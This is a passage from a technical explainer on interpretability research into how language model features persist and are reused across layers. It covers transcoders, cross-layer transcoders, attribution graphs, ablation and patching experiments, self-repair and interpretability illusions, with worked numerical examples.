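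They therefore rely more on other tests. When they steered models towards positive or truthful answers and held the size of the change in output equal, their method did best in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that the latents are useful for steering, but it doesn't test whether two linked latents represent the same feature.

The links are still useful for generating hypotheses. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a latent for positive evaluations from layer 14 to layer 17 and saw a latent for speech split into separate latents for content and attribution.

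### Finding out why two latents match

Suppose a "French" latent has an activation of 3 just before layer 21, and its match has an activation of 3 just after it. Three experiments help to explain the match:

1. Remove the earlier latent's vector, but keep layer 21's attention and MLP outputs fixed. Since the layer only adds to the stream, this amounts to subtracting the vector from the stream after the layer, so the model doesn't need to run again.
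2. Remove the vector and let layer 21 recompute its outputs.
3. Keep the vector but remove what layer 21 adds.

The table shows the later latent's activation after each experiment.

| Explanation | Vector removed, outputs fixed | Vector removed, outputs recomputed | Layer's addition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector persisted | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer 21 read the old feature and wrote it again | 3 | 0 | 0 |
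| Layer 21 wrote the later feature from other information | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The later feature was already in the stream, separately | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The second row assumes that layer 21 erased the old vector or wrote the new one in a different direction. Mixed cases give intermediate values. For example, if the stream already holds 2 units and layer 21 independently adds 1 more in the same direction, removing the old vector leaves 1 unit, and removing the layer's addition leaves 2.

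All these experiments should keep the part of the activation that the SAE can't rebuild, because losing it could also change the later latent. Balcells and colleagues kept it when they removed latents from GPT-2. On average, removing a latent had a larger effect on later latents that were more strongly correlated with it, but the relationship was weak. Their experiment let the next layer recompute its outputs, so it can't distinguish a vector that persisted from one that the layer wrote again.

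A real link between latents can also look like a coincidence. If either of two earlier latents is enough to activate the later one, the later one will still activate when only one of them is removed, so detecting the link requires removing both.

There is some evidence that MLPs often depend on features already in the stream. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the earlier stream latent, which strongly affected the MLP latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs. These pairs were the most likely to interact, so the rate for typical latents is probably lower.

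If the results fit the third row, layer 21 may have recognised French again from the surrounding words, or it may have written a different property, such as "this text has accented letters". Removing vectors can't distinguish these possibilities, because both give the same numbers. A better test is to run both latents on French text without accents and Spanish text with them. If both latents fire on the French but not on the Spanish, they probably represent the same property.

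## Tracing which later features an earlier feature feeds

A "French" latent can persist from layer 10 to layer 20 without anything using it. A "French legal text" latent at layer 20 might depend on it, or might get its information elsewhere. An attribution graph estimates these connections among all the active latents on one prompt. Building one takes some preparation because the paths between latents normally run through MLP blocks, which are hard to trace.

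### Transcoders

An SAE latent adds a known vector to the stream, but the next MLP block feeds that vector to thousands of nonlinear neurons. How much the French latent raises a later latent's activation therefore depends on everything else in the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing SAE latents through MLP blocks either produces unmanageably large circuits or fails to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

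Their alternative, the transcoder, imitates the MLP block. It takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output y:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, while an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder latent computes its activation from a dot product with the residual stream and, when active, adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the stream. If transcoders replace all the MLP blocks, the strength of the direct connection between an early latent and a later one at the same token is the dot product of the early latent's output direction and the later latent's input direction, apart from the rescaling done by normalization.

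Transcoder latents also seem easier to label. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output. The skip transcoders gave a better trade-off between labelling scores and damage to the model's predictions.

### Cross-layer transcoders

If layers 10 to 14 all strengthen the French feature, separate transcoders need five French latents, and the graph shows a chain of five nodes. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one latent instead, because its latents write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents at layer k, and the rebuilt MLP output at layer l, are:

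a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k)

ŷ_l = Σ_k≤l W_dec,k→l a_k

The rebuilt output of layer 14 is a sum of contributions from the latents of layers 1 to 14. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

The cost is size. A model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders. If the stream has d dimensions and each layer has e × d latents, every one of these matrices has e d² entries. Barez and colleagues give the total as:

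e d² (L² + 3L)/2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. With e = 32, its CLT needs 90 matrices of 18.9 million entries each, or about 1.7 billion parameters. That is roughly 14 times as many as GPT-2 small has. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 24 such matrices, or 453 million parameters. For an 80-layer model with 8,192 dimensions, the same formula gives about 7 trillion parameters for the CLT.

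Training a CLT is manageable for smaller models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it rescales the stream.
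2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values. Attention still moves vectors between tokens, but in fixed proportions.
4. Add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstruction.
5. Compute an edge from each node to every later node it can reach. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens.
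6. Prune the nodes and edges that matter little for the output.

After step 4, the result matches the original model exactly on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this however bad the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are right.

The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is:

edge = a_s × Σ_l (d_s,l · J_l e_t)

Here a_s is the source feature's activation, d_s,l is the vector it writes at layer l, and e_t is the target feature's encoder direction. The matrix J_l accounts for all the fixed routes between the two features, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

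### One edge in numbers

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a French latent at layer 10 has an activation of 3. Per unit of activation, it writes (0.5, 0) at layer 10 and (0.2, 0.1) at layer 11. At layer 12, on the same token, the model divides the stream by 3, and a "French legal text" latent then reads the result along (1, 2).

The two dot products are 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The edge is therefore 3 × (0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.9.

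If the French latent is active on an earlier token, its vectors have to pass through attention. Suppose the only route is a head in layer 11 that gives that token 40% of its attention and copies vectors unchanged. If we ignore the head's own rescaling, the edge becomes 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.2. The vector from layer 11 contributes nothing, because that layer's MLP block runs after its attention heads.

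Back on the same token, the target's incoming edges might look like this:

| Source | Edge |
|---|---|
| "French" latent | 0.9 |
| "Legal vocabulary" latent | 1.1 |
| Token embedding | 0.2 |
| Error terms | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

If the target's threshold is 1.5, it fires with an activation of 2.0. Removing the French latent leaves 1.1, and removing the legal one leaves 0.9. Both values are below the threshold, so either removal switches the target off completely, even though each edge supplies only about half of the total. An edge measures the source's contribution, which can be quite different from the effect of removing the source.

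Pruning uses a score for indirect influence. To compute it, we take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The French latent's share of the legal-text latent's input is then 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If the legal-text latent has a 0.4 share of the output token's input, French has an influence of 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 on the output token through this path. The full score adds up the influence along all such paths.

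By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar latents by hand and label the groups. The diagrams in published papers therefore depend on both the pruning threshold and the manual grouping.

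### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could do this from a memorised link between the two cities, or by first inferring that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, latents for Dallas feed latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" feed latents that promote the names of capital cities. Both branches then feed latents that promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, which suggests that the model combines the two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

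To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents in their place. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". This is good evidence that later layers use the state represented by these latents to produce the answer.

The swap is weaker evidence that the "capital" branch contributes to the answer, because California latents might promote "Sacramento" regardless of the question. Repeating the swap in a question about the state's largest city would help rule this out. If the model then answered "Los Angeles", later layers would have to be combining the state with the question.

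### The same kind of step across model sizes

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for a similar intermediate step in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Choosing the right article requires some information about a noun the model hasn't yet produced.

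Only the 14B model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, doing so in over 80% of cases. The two smallest models always chose "a". In the 14B model's graph, latents for "accountant" feed latents that promote "a" or "an", and these raise the probability of "an".

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the noun latents. Setting them to zero made the models worse at examples needing "an" that they had previously got right. Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on the "an" examples the models had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random latents didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the noun latents had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

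The "accountant" direction might raise the score of "an" without acting through any later latent. To test this, the researchers repeated the changes with all the other latents frozen. The effects were much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the benefit must therefore depend on later latents responding to the noun, which is reuse by later layers at the same token position.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have the later part of this mechanism already. When they wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active noun latents than when they chose correctly, and boosting those latents improved the answer.

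The results were less impressive over longer distances. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet, and builds the line around them. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme latents at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger Qwen models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't suit the new sound any better than the original words did, so the rhyme latents mostly affected the choice of the last word.

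### How much of the model the graph captures

Without the error terms and the frozen parts, errors in the replacement model build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts, too few for the replacement to stand in for the original. The match rate would probably be higher on easier text, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident.

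In an attribution graph, computation that the features don't capture appears as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. On some prompts, error nodes make up much of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graphs predict the effects of real interventions fairly well. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one latent's influence on another and the effect of deleting the first was 0.72. Direct edges make this test easier to pass, because with frozen attention the edge and the intervention's effect come from the same dot products, so the intervention is almost certain to confirm the edge. The match is worse for claims about several steps in a row, which are a harder test. When Ameisen and colleagues made the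 same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over many layers.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their absence explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "I can't answer", and latents for well-known people switch them off. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan shows only active latents, so it omits this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

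### Can a CLT skip steps?

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, object that a CLT can reproduce a model's outputs while leaving out steps the model takes. If feature A produces feature B, and B produces feature C, a CLT latent for A can write C directly to the later layer, and the graph then doesn't show B's role.

They demonstrated this on a tiny model with hand-set weights. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), one for each way a pair can differ. The second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 only if both pairs differ.

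A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs rebuilt both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents detected the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. But in the real model, cutting the link between the layers destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer learned the correct two steps.

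The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it uses the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors, whereas standard crosscoders use the sum of their lengths. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

One reader replied that skipped steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. A hand-made lookup table shows how such a wrong prediction could happen. One latent computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and three similar latents cover the other positive cases. Their sum is correct on all 16 combinations of 1 and −1. But for a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the real model outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0.

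Lange and colleagues argued that matching outputs doesn't show that the steps are the same, since two people can multiply by different methods and always get the same answer. Matching outputs seems enough for predicting the model's behaviour, but whether a later layer reads an earlier feature depends on the steps themselves.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. Lange and colleagues regard this as a sign of skipped steps. However, a CLT should also behave this way if features form early and persist, because it is designed to avoid repeating latents.

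Their case study is more convincing. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders contain latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which help to promote "sell". These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no matching latents, and its graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Another reader objected that the CLT might just have missed one feature. Lange and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure which graph is right.

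One suggestion is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, so the penalty may not be enough.

Separate transcoders for each layer are an alternative to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but their graphs are harder to read. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. On another, about Copenhagen, separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT would hide this if the model really does it. Earlier work cited by Lange and colleagues found that separate transcoders can also be unfaithful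 to the model's computation.

A bias towards skipping steps makes the Texas step in the Dallas graph more credible, because the step appears despite that bias. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin becomes less credible, since a CLT could have created it by skipping Texas.

A newer training method improves reconstruction without addressing this problem. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give each token a fixed budget of active latents and let training decide how to divide it among the layers. They compared it with other ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base:

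| Method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK with equal budgets per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that runs through latents without passing through error terms. A latent that skips a real step can raise this score just as much as a correct one, so the improvement doesn't show that the graphs are more faithful. Cross-Layer TopK also used about 14 latents in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and fewer than one in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues link the high count in layer 3 to Lange and colleagues' finding that latents can write to later layers with little penalty.

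The middle layers remain the hardest to rebuild. With equal budgets, over 40% of the variance in layers 15–19 was unexplained. This makes reuse harder to study, because many intermediate steps probably happen in these layers.

A sensible approach is to build both kinds of graph on the same prompts. If a step appears only with separate transcoders, the best way to check whether the CLT skipped it is to intervene on it in the original model.

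### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attends to that token because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt".

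Attribution graphs can also miss why a model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly attributes the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the graph didn't reveal their role.

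*Talking Heads* studied this missing kind of connection by splitting the weight matrices of each attention head into simple components. It found that a few of these components form narrow channels between heads in different layers. In a task of recalling an item from a list, an earlier head uses such a channel to stop a later head from attending to the wrong items. Editing the model along these channels often improved accuracy by more than 20%. A graph with frozen attention would miss this effect, because the signal changes where the later head attends.

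Attention scores can also be traced to features. If the vectors at the current token and the earlier one are each a sum of latents, a head's score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ)

Here i indexes the latents at the current token, j indexes those at the earlier token, d is a latent's direction, and M is a matrix built from the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally example, the important pair might be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The large number of pairs makes the analysis difficult. With 100 active latents at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and several heads may contribute.

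Kamath and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It is not yet standard in open tools. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list attention attribution as an important next step.

### Connections beyond one prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but part of each edge's weight is the same for every prompt. For two latents at the same token, this fixed part is the dot product of the target's encoder direction with everything the source writes before the target's layer. In principle, these fixed weights could show every later latent that a French latent might feed.

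In practice, many of the largest weights mean nothing. Millions of latents share the stream, so some pairs overlap by accident even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires:

adjusted weight = weight × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. If a French latent has a weight of 2 to a latent for baseball scores but the two never fire together, the adjusted weight is 0. If it has a weight of 0.5 to a latent for French legal text, and its strength is 3 whenever the legal text latent fires, the adjusted weight is 1.5. The correction misses cases where one latent always prevents another from firing, because the two never fire together and the adjusted weight is again 0.

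Researchers can also use a latent's connections to later layers to correct its label. Ameisen and colleagues studied a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. From example texts alone, they mistook it for one that represents sums ending in 5, because such sums often came next in the text. *Query Lens* (2026) goes further and interprets a feature by what later modules do with it.

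## Testing by intervention whether later layers use a feature

Suppose an attribution graph shows a "French" latent at layer 10 feeding a "French legal text" latent at layer 20. The graph describes a replacement model with frozen attention, so this link is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, a researcher changes the French feature in the original model during a run, then compares the result with a run without the change.

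### Ablation, patching and steering

Let v be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v · h then measures how strongly the feature is present in the stream h. The standard interventions change this reading in different ways:

- Ablation sets the reading to a fixed neutral value c, which turns h into h + (c − v · h)v.
- Activation patching uses the same formula, but takes c from a run on another text.
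- Steering turns h into h + αv, adding the same amount whatever the reading was.

In the example from the first section, French lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stream is (2.6, 1.8, 2), so the reading is 3. Ablation with c = 0 changes the stream to (0.8, −0.6, 2). Patching in a reading of 5 from another text and steering with α = 2 both add 2 units of French. On an English text with a reading of 0, the same patch would add 5 units, but steering would still add 2.

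Researchers can also replace the whole output of an attention head, an MLP block or a layer. This doesn't require knowing the feature's direction, but it changes many features at once.

A feature is necessary for an output if removing the feature makes the output disappear. It is sufficient if adding it to a run that lacks it produces the output. If a model has two copies of a feature for French and needs only one, each copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary. An intervention is specific if it changes only what the feature should affect. Removing both copies of the French feature should stop the model from writing French without affecting its ability to recall that Paris is the capital of France.

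### Choosing the value, the tokens and the layers

The simplest ablation sets an activation to zero, but this can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, as happened with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Replacing the activation with its average is usually safer, but the average can also be unnatural. For example, if the seven weekdays are represented as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

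Resampling takes the replacement value from a randomly chosen text, so the value is realistic. But the value also reflects that text's content, so one replacement isn't enough. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and still found large differences between them.

The choice of tokens matters because attention can copy a feature from other tokens. If someone removes the French feature at a single comma, a head in the next layer can copy it back from the surrounding words. If they remove it only at layer 10, layer 11 can compute it again. Removing it at every token from layer 10 to layer 40 prevents both, but an effect then doesn't show which layer or token used the feature. It makes sense to start with this broad removal and narrow it only if it has an effect.

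### Direct and total effects

Most experiments measure the effect on logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 means one token is about 33 times as likely as the other.

Suppose the model reads a French sentence, and the logit for "et" is 4 higher than the logit for "and". The French feature directly raises this difference by 0.5, because its direction overlaps with the unembedding row for "et". Layer 25 also reads the feature and raises the difference by another 2.

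| Run | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.0 | |
| French removed, later layers recompute | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| French removed, later layers' outputs held fixed | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| French removed only from layer 25's input | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The change of −2.5 is the total effect, and the change of −0.5 is the direct effect. A large total effect alone doesn't show reuse, because the feature might only act directly on the output. The last row is the best evidence that layer 25 uses the French feature. A feature at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, so any effect it has must pass through attention.

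To test sufficiency, the researcher could patch the French reading into an English translation of the sentence. If this raises the translation's difference from −2 to 0.5, it closes 42% of the 6-unit gap between the two texts, and the model now prefers "et".

### Readable but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed early on that a model may not use a property that a probe can read. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT's output step still predicted words.

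| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
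| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any information was removed. Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not lower accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, so the output step seems to use that information. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. Removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, leaving only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

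These tests were also fairly easy for BERT, because the input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly. They also point out that earlier layers could already have used phrase boundaries, since this experiment changed only the input to the output step.

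### Self-repair

Removing a feature may have little effect even if the model uses it heavily, because later layers can partly compensate. In the worked example, suppose a head in layer 28 adds 1.5 to the logit difference whenever the French feature is missing. The total effect of removing it then shrinks from −2.5 to −1.0, although layer 25 relies on the feature as much as before.

McGrath and colleagues studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. They had expected at least as much damage, since removal could also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Late MLP blocks that normally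 lower the top token's score also lowered it less.

In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Its self-repair therefore can't have come from dropout, which had been a common guess for how models learn it.

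Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text. They define:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

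Part of the explanation is that the final stream is rescaled before the unembedding. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 also makes the final stream 2% shorter. The rescaling then enlarges what is left by 2%, so the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head to zero distorts the rescaling more than other kinds of ablation do.

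Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that oppose whatever an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair in general happens because ablation removes opposition that was already present, not because the model detects damage and repairs it. On this view, the amount of apparent repair depends on how far the ablation moves the feature.

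The clearest case of backup occurs when GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to a shop and must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the name lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing these heads together with eight known backup heads has an effect 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects, so testing the heads only one at a time would badly underestimate their importance.

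A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use something, while a large one is still decent evidence that it does. The amount of repair varies too much to correct a small effect by assuming 70% repair and dividing by 0.3. A better approach is to compare each later component's contribution before and after the ablation, then ablate the original target together with any components whose contributions grew. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair when the goal is to find a circuit's main components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect.

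Removing the feature from only one later component's input may cause less compensation than removing it everywhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared the two approaches on retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, in the small model Pythia-410M. Fully removing these heads made backup heads contribute more. Removing only their direct input to selected later heads left the backup heads almost unchanged, although some other heads did respond.

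Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and layers and their direct effects on the next token. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair of features as an open question, so we don't know how often a model would make up for a missing "French" feature.

### The next layer often pushes back

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, when models run normally, what one layer adds tends to point partly against what the previous layer added. This held in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The cosine similarity between the two additions averages about −0.2, so if both vectors have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

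Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the earlier layer causes this opposition by changing the size of its contribution. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. The next layer also responded selectively to small changes along the main directions in the earlier layer's output, often either cancelling a change completely or amplifying it by about half. The researchers suggest that each layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this explanation.

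If layer 11 cancels most of a French vector added at layer 10 to steer the model, later layers may hardly respond even though they normally use French. Earlier work needed up to ten times a feature's highest natural value to steer effectively, and Patrawala and colleagues think this kind of cancellation may be one reason. A simple check is to measure the French reading again one or two layers after adding the vector.

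### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Self-repair can hide a real effect, but patching can also create a false one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a tiny network to explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the third value. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it was 5.

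| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch in the last row works perfectly, although the network normally uses neither value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0 without the patch. Patching along a mix of the two uses the variation in the first to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

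Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name is in the first or second name position, and later heads read this. The MLP block in layer 8 seems to play no real part. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to have the largest possible effect when patched. In the table, 0% means a patch left the logit difference between the names unchanged, and anything above 100% means it reversed the model's preference on average.

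| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP carried the name position, replacing all its activations should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction, but it slightly strengthened the original answer. A trained direction had an even larger effect when the MLP's weights were random. The direction in the residual stream, however, passed every test. The stream is a safer place to patch because all the information later layers get about a token from earlier layers passes through it.

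Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the training method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that good directions often include a part that the next step ignores, so removing that part isn't a fair test. When they apply the test to the correct value in the tiny network, the third, the output falls from 5 to 1.8.

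That example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. The output is 5 when that vector is scaled back to length 1, as the patching formula requires. The misleading mix also gives 5, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the tiny example, since rotating the hidden values would swap the roles.

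Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed which name the model chose in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. In their own replication, patching succeeded 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also criticise a related experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only mean "give this answer", so it needs to be tested on other facts.

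Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection about accuracy. They argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Both sides agree that the residual stream carries the name position and the MLP mostly doesn't, but they disagree about whether a careful researcher would have been misled. Reporting how often the answer changes, as well as the average shift in logits, would have made the weak result obvious.

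### When a feature arrives too late

A later layer can reuse a feature only if it has the right weights to use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon (the "bridge" between the two facts) and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If the bridge becomes available only at layer 25, and the weights that store facts about Lennon are in earlier layers, it is too late for the model to look up his spouse.

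Biran and colleagues tested when the bridge appears by inserting activations into another prompt that gets the model to describe them. At the token "Imagine", they could decode the bridge in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer appeared at the last token, typically several layers later. We would expect this order if the model works through the question in steps.

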